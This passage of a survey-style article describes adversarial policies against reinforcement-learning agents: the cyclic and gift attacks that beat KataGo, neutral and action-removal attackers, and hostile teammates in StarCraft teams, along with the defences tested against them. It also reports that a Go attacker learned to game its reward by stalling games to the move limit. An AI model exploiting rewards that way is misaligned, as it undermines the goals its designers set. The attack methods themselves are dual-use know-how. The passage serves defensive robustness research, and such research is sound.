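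The prey mostly fled to the edges of the map at full speed. This strategy was specific to these victims, although it looks more like good evasion than an attempt to confuse them. Against hand-written predators, the same prey got caught slightly more often than the simple straight-line prey, 31% against 26%. The attack worked even when the prey couldn't see the predators, so hiding a team's positions may not protect it if the attacker can practise against it.

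Ma and colleagues tested three defences. Neither five rounds of retraining against successive attackers nor continual fine-tuning during deployment stopped the attack. The third defence, having the victims switch among several policies, changed the attack's effect by less than 0.3% when the attackers had trained against all of those policies. When they had trained against only a third of them, the effect shrank by about 13% on average over 30 set-ups, though it grew in a few. Switching therefore helps only to the extent that the attacker hasn't trained against the policies, and Ma and colleagues recommend replacing them periodically and making them more diverse.

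### Attackers outside the game

An attacker may not need to be an opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained attackers that had no part in the victim's task, such as neutral soldiers in StarCraft II and other cars on a simulated road.

These attackers can't use the victim's reward, because it is private, and making the victim lose isn't the same as winning themselves. Peng and colleagues instead rewarded them for visibly damaging the victims or delaying their task, which can both make the victims fail. Since an attacker sees only its surroundings, a network with memory estimates its reward at each step. Training adjusts these estimates until their sum matches the outcome of the whole episode, which is available to the attacker.

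The attack worked in all six reported scenarios. In the four StarCraft scenarios, the victims' success rate fell from 95–100% to 10% or less. On a simulated highway with three victim cars, three attackers and two other vehicles, the success rate fell from 100% to 12%. At an intersection, it fell from 72% to 28%.

It's less clear what the driving results show about the victims. Gleave and colleagues avoided tasks like driving because even the best possible driver may fail if others behave badly enough. Three hostile cars can box in a good driver, and rewarding them for causing delay gives them a reason to get in the way. A masking test would help show whether the victims failed because they were confused or because they were blocked.

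Retraining involved a familiar trade-off. In one StarCraft scenario, it raised the victims' win rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. Peng and colleagues also tested two published defences in the simplest scenario, a duel between two soldiers. With CAMP, which was built to withstand altered observations, the victim won 6% of games. This is unsurprising because the attack doesn't alter observations. With PATROL, which trains the victim as part of a formal game between attacker and defender, the victim won 82% of games, but its win rate fell to 38% after the researchers retrained the attackers and changed their number.

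### Taking away the victim's moves

All these attackers left the victim free to choose any legal action. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studied an attacker that deletes some of the victim's actions before the victim chooses. The attacker must control the platform the agent runs on, which is a much stronger assumption than controlling another player. Something similar could happen if someone disabled a robot's motor or removed a software service that an agent relied on.

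The main experiments used simplified poker games in which the victim could face between 6 and 5,531 distinct situations. In the largest game, a victim with a neural network lost 0.09 points a hand when nobody interfered, 0.63 when the program removed actions at random, and 3.00 when a trained attacker chose what to remove. The victim's loss against the trained attacker rose from 2.2 times its loss against random removal in a game with about 50 situations to 4.8 times in the largest. In a separate test where both interfered in the same number of situations, about 65, the victim lost 2.32 points against the attacker and 1.03 against random removal, so the attacker's advantage doesn't come from removing more.

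The attacker gains by choosing where to interfere. As an approximation, the victim's loss is

$$\Delta V \approx \sum_{h} \rho(h)\,\bigl[Q(h, a^*) - Q(h, a_f)\bigr]$$

where the sum runs over the situations $h$ in which the attacker interferes, $\rho(h)$ is how often the victim reaches that situation, and the bracket is the difference in value between its best action $a^*$ and the action $a_f$ it must take instead. A situation that comes up in 20% of hands and costs 2 points each time adds 0.4 to the average loss. One that comes up in 1% of hands and costs 10 points adds only 0.1. The formula ignores how interference in one situation changes the value of later ones.

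A small grid game in which the victim had to reach a goal while avoiding a pursuer shows the same thing. Always removing the victim's "up" move made no difference, because the victim found another route. A trained attacker that removed different moves in different places lowered the victim's average score from +0.70 to −0.58.

More training didn't help the poker victims. One victim lost 0.58 points a hand when the attacker interfered only after training, and 2.65 after it had trained further under the attack. One likely reason is that its opponent was learning too and could exploit moves that the victim couldn't avoid. Some of the loss may also be impossible to train away, because a player who can't fold at the crucial moment will lose money however well it plays the rest of the hand. Action removal therefore differs from the attack on the confused runner, whose network could have won by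 ignoring the attacker.

Kujur tried two defences. Removing actions at random during training reduced the loss from 2.45 points to 1.82, but the margins of error overlap. Training under a set of fixed random restrictions gave a loss of 2.64, no better than no defence. Kujur suggests protecting the few situations where losing an option does the most harm, but didn't test this. The experiments used only games with at most five actions, so it's unclear how the results apply to robots with continuous movements.

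### Does a population of opponents help?

Gleave and colleagues suggested scaling up their defence by training victims against a growing pool of opponents. The victims in their experiments had already trained against random older versions of their opponents, so a pool of past policies isn't enough by itself. More elaborate methods choose or create opponents deliberately. PSRO (policy-space response oracles) works out the best mixture of the policies in the pool and trains a new policy to beat that mixture. League training, which DeepMind used for StarCraft II, adds agents trained mainly to find weaknesses in the others.

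In theory, the approach behind PSRO drives exploitability to zero if each new policy is an exact best response, but each round requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem, and the number of rounds can be very large. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) compared seven algorithms on a limited training budget, using 7,000 runs across five games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. One game was a version of tic-tac-toe where players can't see each other's moves. PSRO did poorly in most of the games, and neither it nor a method based on averaging past policies beat well-tuned self-play with PPO and similar methods.

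The self-play in this study included an unusually large bonus for keeping the policy random, which matters because predictable policies are easy to exploit, as Littman's soccer players showed. The comparison also doesn't settle how well training with populations works, because Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original version of PSRO, stopped every run at 10 million steps, and found signs that all the algorithms would have kept improving.

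*Reinforcement Learning*, Zihan Ding's 2026 dissertation at Princeton, reports a test on a much larger game, the video game Street Fighter II. After training policies by several methods, the researchers froze the best ones and used PPO to train an exploiter against each. A policy with no weaknesses would hold the exploiter to wins in half the games. The table gives results for policies playing on the left and right sides of the screen, with Elo ratings, where a higher number means a stronger player:

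| Training method | Best Elo rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| Opponents drawn evenly from past versions | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Two agents training only against each other | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Training against the game's built-in AI | not rated | 99% / 99% |

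League training and PSRO produced the strongest players, but these were nearly as easy to exploit as the rest. League training used about 14 times as many steps as training two agents against each other, but the exploiters' win rates differ by no more than the margins of error. People could also beat the trained policies fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment. A high rating in such a population is therefore weak evidence of security.

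Training against a pool of earlier opponents can even slow learning. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared training against the current policy with training against saved earlier ones in a card game. With PPO and a limited training budget, using earlier opponents lowered win rates by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points, perhaps because the agent spent time on opponents it could already beat. The experiment did not measure exploitability, and longer training might reverse the result.

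The best evidence for training against populations comes from a cooperative task in which agents are supposed to share fairly. *Learning to Contest* (2026) measured how much a selfish agent could take, on a scale where 1 is a fair outcome and 6 is the outcome with no protection. Training against one fixed selfish agent reduced the figure to between 1.90 and 2.24, and training against a growing pool of learned exploiters reduced it to between 1.20 and 1.51. But those figures come from an exploiter that learned to back off when the others contested its claims. When many agents wanted the same thing, a cruder opponent that always claimed it took more than the trained exploiter did.

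## The attack on the superhuman Go program KataGo, and the defences that followed

The humanoid runner that Gleave and colleagues attacked wasn't very good at its game, so its failure might only show that weak policies are vulnerable. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo, although it played so badly that a novice could beat it. KataGo's developer and other researchers have since tried several defences, and retrained attackers have beaten all of them.

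In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, which stays on the board as long as it has at least one empty point next to it. The opponent captures the whole group by filling the last one. A player may pass instead of placing a stone. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

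### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these to build a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Each addition is called a visit, and the number of visits per move measures how far KataGo looks ahead.

To decide where to add the next position, the search starts at the current position $x$ and steps to the next position $c$ with the highest value of

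$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

It repeats this step until it leaves the existing tree. On the opponent's turns, it picks the move that looks worst for KataGo. Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimate over everything searched beyond $c$, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the network's probability for the move that leads to $c$, $S$ is the number of positions searched from a given point onwards, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good, and the second favours likely moves that have been searched little. When the visits run out, KataGo usually plays the move it has searched most.

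Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\alpha = 1$ and $S(x) = 101$. Move A has 49 visits, an average value of 0.60 and a probability of 0.5, so it scores $0.60 + 0.5 \times 10/50 = 0.70$. Move B would save a group in danger, but the network gives it a probability of only 0.01. It has no visits and a provisional value of 0.55, so it scores $0.55 + 0.01 \times 10/1 = 0.65$, and the next visit goes to A. With more visits, the search will eventually try B. But it evaluates new positions with the same network, so if the network doesn't detect the danger, the search may have to reach the capture itself before its averages change.

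Wang and colleagues estimate that, without search, the KataGo network they attacked plays like a weak professional, and that it plays better than any human above about 128 search visits per move. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

### Training the attacker

The researchers assumed grey-box access to KataGo's network. KataGo is open source, so anyone who can run a copy has at least this much access. The researchers also kept KataGo's policy frozen.

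The attacker learned in much the same way as KataGo, with a smaller network and its own search, but it played against KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does, which would be wrong here. Using KataGo's network predicts its replies perfectly when KataGo doesn't search, but underestimates its strength when it does. Simulating KataGo's search as well would be more accurate, but it multiplies the computation by the number of visits in that search.

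An untrained attacker would lose every game to the full-strength KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions and switched to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the newest network playing without search, they repeatedly doubled the number of KataGo's search visits per move, up to 131,072.

### Winning by passing

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It secured one corner of the board and scattered stones across the rest, which KataGo dominated. A human would regard those stray stones as lost. KataGo passed, as if the game were over, and the attacker passed too, which ended the game. But under the rules in use, stray stones mostly stay on the board for scoring, and they kept KataGo from getting points for the area around them, so the attacker's corner was enough to win. After its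 last move in these games, KataGo predicted that it would win by about 135 points on average, although it was one move away from losing by 86.

KataGo had trained on these rules, and the researchers had configured it to play by them. Applying them here still looks like a technicality, because players in a human game would have agreed to remove the stray stones.

Training the exploit took only 20 GPU-days (days of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The exploit was also easy to stop. It failed once KataGo used 32 visits, and it lost every game after the researchers added a rule that KataGo must not pass while it has useful moves left. That rule created a small weakness, because passing is the best move in some positions. Another attacker learned to set up such positions, and it beat only the patched version.

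### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program. This one found a much more serious weakness:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. The attacker slowly builds a wall around the outside of the ring.
3. It fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

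KataGo has plenty of time to escape, for example by capturing the small group inside the ring. In one game that the researchers analysed, the attacker began its encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189. They think a player with a few months' experience might have found the right move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the ring was captured.

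The attacker won all 1,048 of its games against the patched program when that program played without search. Against the original program it won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at 10 million. The last two figures rest on 50 games each, so they could easily be off by ten percentage points. On a public Go server, the attacker ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 games. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats people, and people beat the attacker, which is the same sort of cycle as with the runner.

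More search helps KataGo, but not enough to stop the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, took ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing move at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But attackers that train against more search learn to set deeper traps. In games against a 10-million-visit KataGo, the last chance to save the ring came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games against the 1,600-visit version. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at a million, and it still chose a losing move in every one.

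### Other programs, and a human attacker

Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the attacker was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves.

People can adapt the attack better than the attacking program can. Pelrine studied the program's games and then used the method without a computer's help, winning 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that someone else ran on the public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a huge advantage, and he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Others have since repeated the attack on several more programs, including the closed-source FineArt. Keeping a policy secret therefore gives weak protection if attackers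 can practise on a similar program.

### Measuring a defence by the cost of breaking it

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network. It used adaptive attacks against each one because a victim trained against one attacker may have learned to beat only that attacker.

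Timbers and colleagues had suggested considering the attacker's training as well as its winnings. Tseng and colleagues turned this into a measure, and define the robustness of a policy $\pi$ at level $p$ as

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\sigma}\,\{\,C(\sigma) : \sigma \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\}$$

where $C(\sigma)$ is the computing needed to train the attacker $\sigma$, which may use no more computing per move than the victim does. Nobody can try every attacker, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on this number, and a cheaper attack may exist. There is also a trivial limit. Anyone who repeats the victim's whole training gets an equal opponent that wins half the time, so a result is interesting only if the attacker costs much less than the victim.

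The table gives win rates by the victim's number of visits. The attackers always used 600 visits. The last column gives the attacker's total training compute as a percentage of the victim's. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% for the original attack, but Tseng and colleagues later estimated KataGo's training compute to be higher.

| Victim | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Relative cost |
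|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, hand-made positions | Retrained cyclic | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | Retrained cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Same | "Gift" | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024, hand-made positions | Retrained cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
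| Same | New "atari" attacker | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Same | New "stall" attacker | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The totals include the compute used to train any earlier attacker that a new one started from. Someone who already has an attacker needs far less. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days of extra training, about 0.7% of the compute used to train that network.

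### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began running 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against the new network at 32 visits.

The patches stopped that attacker until Wang and colleagues trained it further against the patched networks. Its win rate then recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, with a slightly different version of the same trick. Wu had warned of something like this in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, where he posted as lightvector. He noted that the network had improved mainly in positions a few moves before the capture, and he thought anyone who closed the trap earlier could probably still exploit it.

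Tseng and colleagues beat KataGo's December 2023 network with two attacks, and in February 2024 Wu added positions from both to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the "gift" attacker's from 91% to zero at 512. The team then trained another cyclic attacker, which builds a larger, more elongated ring, and it beat the May network in most games even at 65,536 visits. Their headline figure against this defence is higher, with the attacker's win rate recovering from 0% to 92% using 8% of the compute used to train the victim, but they don't give the number of visits for it.

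In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, predicting that it can capture one in return. But the attacker has arranged the board so that the recapture would break Go's rule against repeating an earlier position. A group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost then survives. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, KataGo's developer explained that the rule almost never affects the best move, and that similar shapes are common and usually harmless. When he changed the rule, the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same, so it had apparently learned to ignore the rule.

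The mistake shows up within two or three moves, so search corrects it fairly easily, and the attack weakened sharply when KataGo used more than 1,024 visits. Pelrine could reproduce the attack when KataGo used one visit, but not when it used 256 or 512.

During training, the gift attacker also found a loophole in its own reward. It learned to prolong games to the 900-move limit, where the program scored the board as it stood, so the attacker could win from positions it would have lost if play had continued. At one point, 59% of games ended this way. Counting these games as losses for the attacker reduced the share to 22%, and penalising them more than the heaviest ordinary defeat reduced it to zero.

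### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo may have seen too few kinds of attack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained the 2022 network against the original attacker, retrained the attacker against the resulting network, and alternated in this way for nine rounds. In each round of defence, 18% of the games were against the latest attacker, a far larger share than in KataGo's official training. The rest were self-play, to preserve the program's general strength.

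Each new victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training with, at 256 visits. It also beat all the earlier attackers. Normal play became slightly weaker. The final victim lost about two-thirds of its games to the 2022 network but was still clearly superhuman. Gleave and colleagues saw a more severe form of this trade-off in their retrained runner.

The attackers kept finding new versions of the ring, some with a large or tiny group inside it and some in a different part of the board. To a human, these are all the same attack and call for the same response. Yet the last attacker in the series, which no victim had trained against, won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It also won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against.

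As a separate check, the team trained two attackers without access to the intermediate victims. The first, called the "atari" attacker, leaves many of its own stones in atari, where the opponent can capture them on the next move, while it closes the ring. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The second passes on its first few moves, and its win rate fell from 91% to 5% over the same range.

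The last attacker of the series shows that 4,096 visits don't make the final victim safe. It trained against no more than 512 visits, and its method still worked at 65,536. The researchers can't explain why some attacks carry over to deeper search and others don't. An attacker's progress is also hard to predict, and one that has stopped improving may only be stuck for a while. The original cyclic attacker improved little for several hundred GPU-days and then suddenly learned to beat KataGo running deep search.

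Over the nine rounds, the defence took 282 GPU-days and the attacks 5,114, about 18 times as much. Fixing a known weakness therefore takes far less compute than finding the next one. This helps a defender who expects to face only known attacks. But a defender who wants to close every hole has to keep repeating the search, while an attacker needs to find only one hole.

### A different type of network

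All the affected programs whose design is public use convolutional networks. Each layer of these networks mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so connecting distant parts of the board takes many layers. A ring of stones can stretch across much of the board, and Wu suggested that the networks had learned to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups.

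Tseng and colleagues tested one defence by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which every part of the board can draw on every other part directly. The program learned entirely by playing itself and won two of three games against professionals. Without further training, the original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the program when the program used 512 visits per move. After retraining, the attacker won 78% when the program used 65,536 visits, a level at which it was probably superhuman. Pelrine also beat the program and found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack.

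The relative compute of 467% makes the transformer look like the most robust of the three defences, but the figure is high mostly because the transformer had so little training. Retraining the existing attacker took 409 GPU-days, about 73% of the compute used to train the victim. As the transformer trained and got stronger, it also became more vulnerable to the original attacker.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the probability of a successful attack was 24% against this network and 70% against a purely convolutional network of the same depth. Both networks learned from a million human games rather than from self-play. This is an improvement against known attacks, but KataGo also made such an improvement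 after 2022, and a test on old games can't show how the network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

### Why the flaw persists

The transformer result is strong evidence that convolutions aren't the root cause. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an online discussion of the attack, adds that convolutional networks that look at a wider neighbourhood did no better, though those networks had trained on old KataGo games, which makes the comparison less reliable. A much deeper transformer might still solve the problem, but Tseng and colleagues doubt it because their transformer misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board, where it has far less distance to cover.

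A more likely cause is that self-play rarely produces rings. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer points out that fights between large groups vary enormously. Self-play covers the ordinary ones fairly well, but rings are too rare for the network to learn. This would explain why programs with different networks share the flaw. It also fits how quickly KataGo learned to handle each variant once it appeared in training.

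But a lack of examples can't fully explain the weakness. The victims in the nine-round experiment played almost a fifth of their games against ring-building attackers, and they still failed when the shape changed. The networks seem to have learned a collection of particular shapes rather than the general idea, which people learn from a few games. Wang and colleagues found a hint of this inside KataGo's network, where a few components in one layer responded very differently when the researchers changed a single stone to break a ring. Training on hand-made positions altered the same components. These components may be a good place to look for the cause, though the researchers don't claim to have found it.

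If self-play is the problem, training against a more varied set of opponents might help. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO or DeepNash, a method that aims for a Nash equilibrium and has mastered the board game Stratego. Neither has been tested against the cyclic attack. In the Street Fighter experiments, exploiters beat policies from PSRO and league training almost as easily as they beat the others, so more varied opponents may not help much.

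Another suggestion is to let the victim keep learning while an attacker trains against it, so that it is no longer a fixed target. This would probably make the attack much harder, but it would also let opponents influence what the victim learns, which is the danger Mavroudis and colleagues see in online learning.

The defences made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply. The undefended network lost 72% of its games even at 10 million visits, while the May 2024 network lost 56% at 65,536. Attackers also need more training to reach a given win rate against deep search. The defences helped little at shallow search, where the "atari" attacker learned to beat the nine-round victim at 256 visits sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended KataGo. Results against human attackers were mixed. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy one of the new attacks against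 the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but he succeeded with the larger ring on his third try, at 4,096.

All of this concerns networks from May 2024 or earlier. KataGo released a larger and stronger type of network that month, but Tseng and colleagues left it out because adapting their software to it would have taken too much work. No one seems to have published a test of the newer networks against retrained attackers since, so it is unclear whether they still have the flaw.

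## Cooperative teams with one hostile member

The attackers in the Go experiments were opponents, and Go programs train against players that try to beat them. A cooperative team usually trains only with teammates that share its reward, so it gets no practice at handling a teammate that works against it. Such a teammate is called a Byzantine agent, which appears to belong to the team but may behave in any way, including maliciously.

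Most experiments on teams with a hostile member use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in StarCraft II. Each unit on one side is a separate agent with a limited view, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. The map "3m" has three marines on each side, "8m" has eight, and "MMM" adds a medivac, which heals the other units. Teams win mainly by focusing fire on one enemy at a time and by kiting, where a unit steps out of range so that an enemy chases it instead of shooting.

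### Why teammates depend on one another

Centralised training adjusts all the policies together, so each agent learns to act in ways that work well with the others' usual behaviour. It doesn't learn to check whether its teammates are still cooperating, because they nearly always cooperate during training.

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from a battle of four marines against three. A hostile marine walked forward, as a healthy marine does when it is about to shield the others. Two marines at half health retreated, which would have been right if the hostile marine had been shielding them. Their retreat exposed a weaker marine, and the enemy killed it immediately. Marines in this benchmark can't shoot their own side, so the hostile marine caused this death through its movement alone.

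### Control of a single agent

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues measured the damage that one compromised agent can do to teams trained with two standard algorithms, MADDPG and QMIX, in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). MADDPG trains each agent's policy with a critic that takes every agent's actions as input. QMIX gives each agent a function $Q^i$ that estimates the value of its possible actions, and combines these estimates into one for the whole team, $Q^{tot}$.

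The attacker took over one agent and replaced its actions on a chosen share of steps, while the teammates' policies stayed frozen. Liu and colleagues tried four strategies:

- acting at random, at random moments;
- interfering only when the agent's own policy strongly preferred one action, which suggests that the action matters;
- learning to change the teammates' behaviour as much as possible;
- learning to make the team's total reward as low as possible.

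At its strongest, the second strategy cut the team's reward by 33% in a navigation task, by about 86% in a game of deception and by up to 89.6% in StarCraft. The QMIX team normally won 95.5% of its battles on the 3m map. It won between 18% and 32%, depending on the strategy, when a white-box attacker changed one marine's actions on a quarter of the steps, and none when the attacker controlled the marine throughout.

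Under most of the StarCraft attacks, the compromised marine ran away until its teammates were dead. Two marines will usually lose to three however sensibly they behave, so some of the loss is unrelated to trust.

The navigation task is better evidence that agents depend on their teammates. Three agents had to cover three landmarks, and normally covered 1.61 on average. If all three contribute equally, the two honest agents should still cover about 1.07. With one agent compromised throughout, the team covered only 0.49 to 0.69, so the honest agents must have done worse too. In one replay, the compromised agent left its landmark just before a teammate reached another. The teammate stopped between the two empty landmarks and stayed there for the rest of the episode.

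### Steering the majority

In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a hostile agent to lead its teammates into bad actions rather than run away, which would waste most of its influence. The attacker needs no access to its teammates' networks, but it trains in a simulator where it can see the full state.

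A natural way to measure influence is mutual information, which is how much the attacker's action $a^\alpha$ reveals about a teammate's next action $a^i$:

$$I(a^\alpha; a^i) = H(a^i) - H(a^i \mid a^\alpha)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and both terms are also conditioned on the current state and the teammates' current actions. The attacker can raise this number without influencing anyone. Because the teammates' policies are frozen and the attacker's is not, the easiest way for it to shrink the last term is to go along with what the teammates were already going to do. Li and colleagues therefore dropped that term.

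The first term alone rewards making teammates unpredictable, which may not hurt the team much. So they replaced it with a measure of how closely each teammate's predicted action matches a harmful target. The attacker's full reward is

$$r = r^\alpha + \lambda \sum_i \text{closeness}(\hat a^i, \tau^i)$$

where $r^\alpha$ is the reward for the team's failure, $\hat a^i$ is the predicted action of teammate $i$, $\tau^i$ is its target and $\lambda$ sets the balance. A second learning agent picks the targets during training, by trial and error, to make the team fail as badly as possible. It learned to set definite targets for the teammates that were easy to influence and vaguer ones for the rest.

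This attack did better than four earlier ones in 10 of 12 simulated tasks, half of them StarCraft battles. In a battle of ten against eleven, it split the team into two groups that reached the enemy at different times, and the survivors then fired at scattered targets.

Li and colleagues also tested the new attack on ten small physical robots that had learned to gather in one place. Under the earlier attacks, the hostile robot wandered off and the others gathered as usual. Under the new attack, it lured one robot away to join it. The difference was statistically significant over ten trials, but eight of the nine honest robots still gathered.

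### Attacks on the teammates that come to help

A team may learn to cover for one failing member. The attack in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) exploits this by hitting the helpers as well. It has three parts:

1. A network that predicts the next states of the game looks for the moment when an attack would lower $Q^{tot}$ the most.
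2. At that moment, the attacker picks an agent at random and forces it to take the action with the lowest $Q^{tot}$.
3. For the next three steps, it does the same to the agents most likely to respond.

The method identifies the agents likely to compensate for the first attack by calculating how much that attack lowered $Q^{tot}$ and adjusting every other agent's values in the direction that would make up the loss. It then targets the agents whose preferences shift most.

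Across six maps, the attack cut the win rate of an undefended QMIX team from 98.7% to 39.4%, while random interference cut it to 78.6%. On the 8m map, the win rate fell from 97.6% to 11.4%. The attack did less damage when it picked the helpers and the moments at random.

This attack differs from the threat of a single hostile member because the attacker briefly controls several agents at once, three of them on the 8m map. It also needs the team's joint value estimate, $Q^{tot}$, which a deployed team doesn't use. The attack is therefore more useful as a training opponent than as a prediction of what an outsider could do.

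### Training against generated attackers

An attacker with a fixed policy is part of the environment, as the frozen victims were in the robot experiments, so ordinary team algorithms can train against it. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the attackers. RARL trains one attacker that adapts to the team, and RAP draws attackers from a group. ROMANCE evolves a varied set of attackers, each of which learns when to attack and forces one agent at a time to take the action with the lowest estimated value for that agent. Lee and colleagues' own method, WALL, trains the team against the Wolfpack attack.

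The table gives average win rates over six maps:

| Training | No attack | Random attack | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| RARL | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| RAP | 94.7% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

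ROMANCE worked well against the kind of attacker it had trained with. Against Wolfpack, it did no better than training on random interference, even though its training attackers were far more sophisticated. Those attackers targeted only one agent at a time, so the team could learn to rely on the other agents.

WALL has the best figure in every column. But the Wolfpack attackers in the test differed from those in training only in their random seed, so the results don't show how well WALL would do against a new strategy.

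### Training with interaction deliberately broken

In May 2026, the same laboratory introduced an attack that targets coordination directly instead of looking for the actions with the lowest value (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). WALL's win rate dropped sharply under this attack.

At the start of each training episode, the IBAL method randomly splits the team into two groups. It blanks out the parts of each agent's observation that carry the most information about the other group, so that the two groups can't see each other. With some probability, it also replaces the smaller group's actions with ones as unrelated as possible to the larger group's. In the battles, the replacement action was usually to retreat. IBAL raises the probability of replacement once the team wins often enough.

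Practising with many different splits is meant to keep the team from depending on any particular teammate. On 8m, a healthy marine learned to step forward and hold the line when another was in trouble. On MMM, when the attack drove the medivac away, injured units followed it, got healed and returned to the fight.

In the most convincing test, which involved no attacker, Lee and colleagues removed one randomly chosen unit before the battle. IBAL still won 88.4% of battles on 8m and 88.7% on MMM, while most other methods got much worse. The win rates were lower, at 78.1% and 71.9%, when they added random noise to observations instead of blanking them out completely.

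IBAL also outperformed the earlier defences on their own attacks. But the tests again used new seeds of known attacks, and nobody trained a new attacker to defeat the finished team. The Go experiments suggest that training such an attacker is the test that matters.

### Beliefs about who is hostile

None of these methods makes the team work out who the traitor is. Li and colleagues, whose work includes the battle of four marines against three, try to do that. They treat the problem as a Bayesian game, in which players don't know one another's types. Each episode randomly starts with either every agent honest or one hostile, and this doesn't change until the episode ends. Each agent keeps a belief, a probability for each possibility, and updates it from what it observes.

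For a possible assignment of types $\theta$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta \mid \text{action}) = \frac{P(\text{action} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\text{action} \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

In training, nobody is hostile in half of the games, and in the other half each agent is equally likely to be the traitor. For marines A, B, C and D, that is a 12.5% chance each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D retreats at a moment when an honest marine would retreat 10% of the time and a hostile one 80% of the time. The numerator for "D is hostile" is $0.125 \times 0.8 = 0.1$. For all the other possibilities together it is $0.875 \times 0.1 = 0.0875$. The probability that D is hostile is therefore $0.1 / 0.1875$, or about 53%. A second retreat in the same circumstances raises it to 90%:

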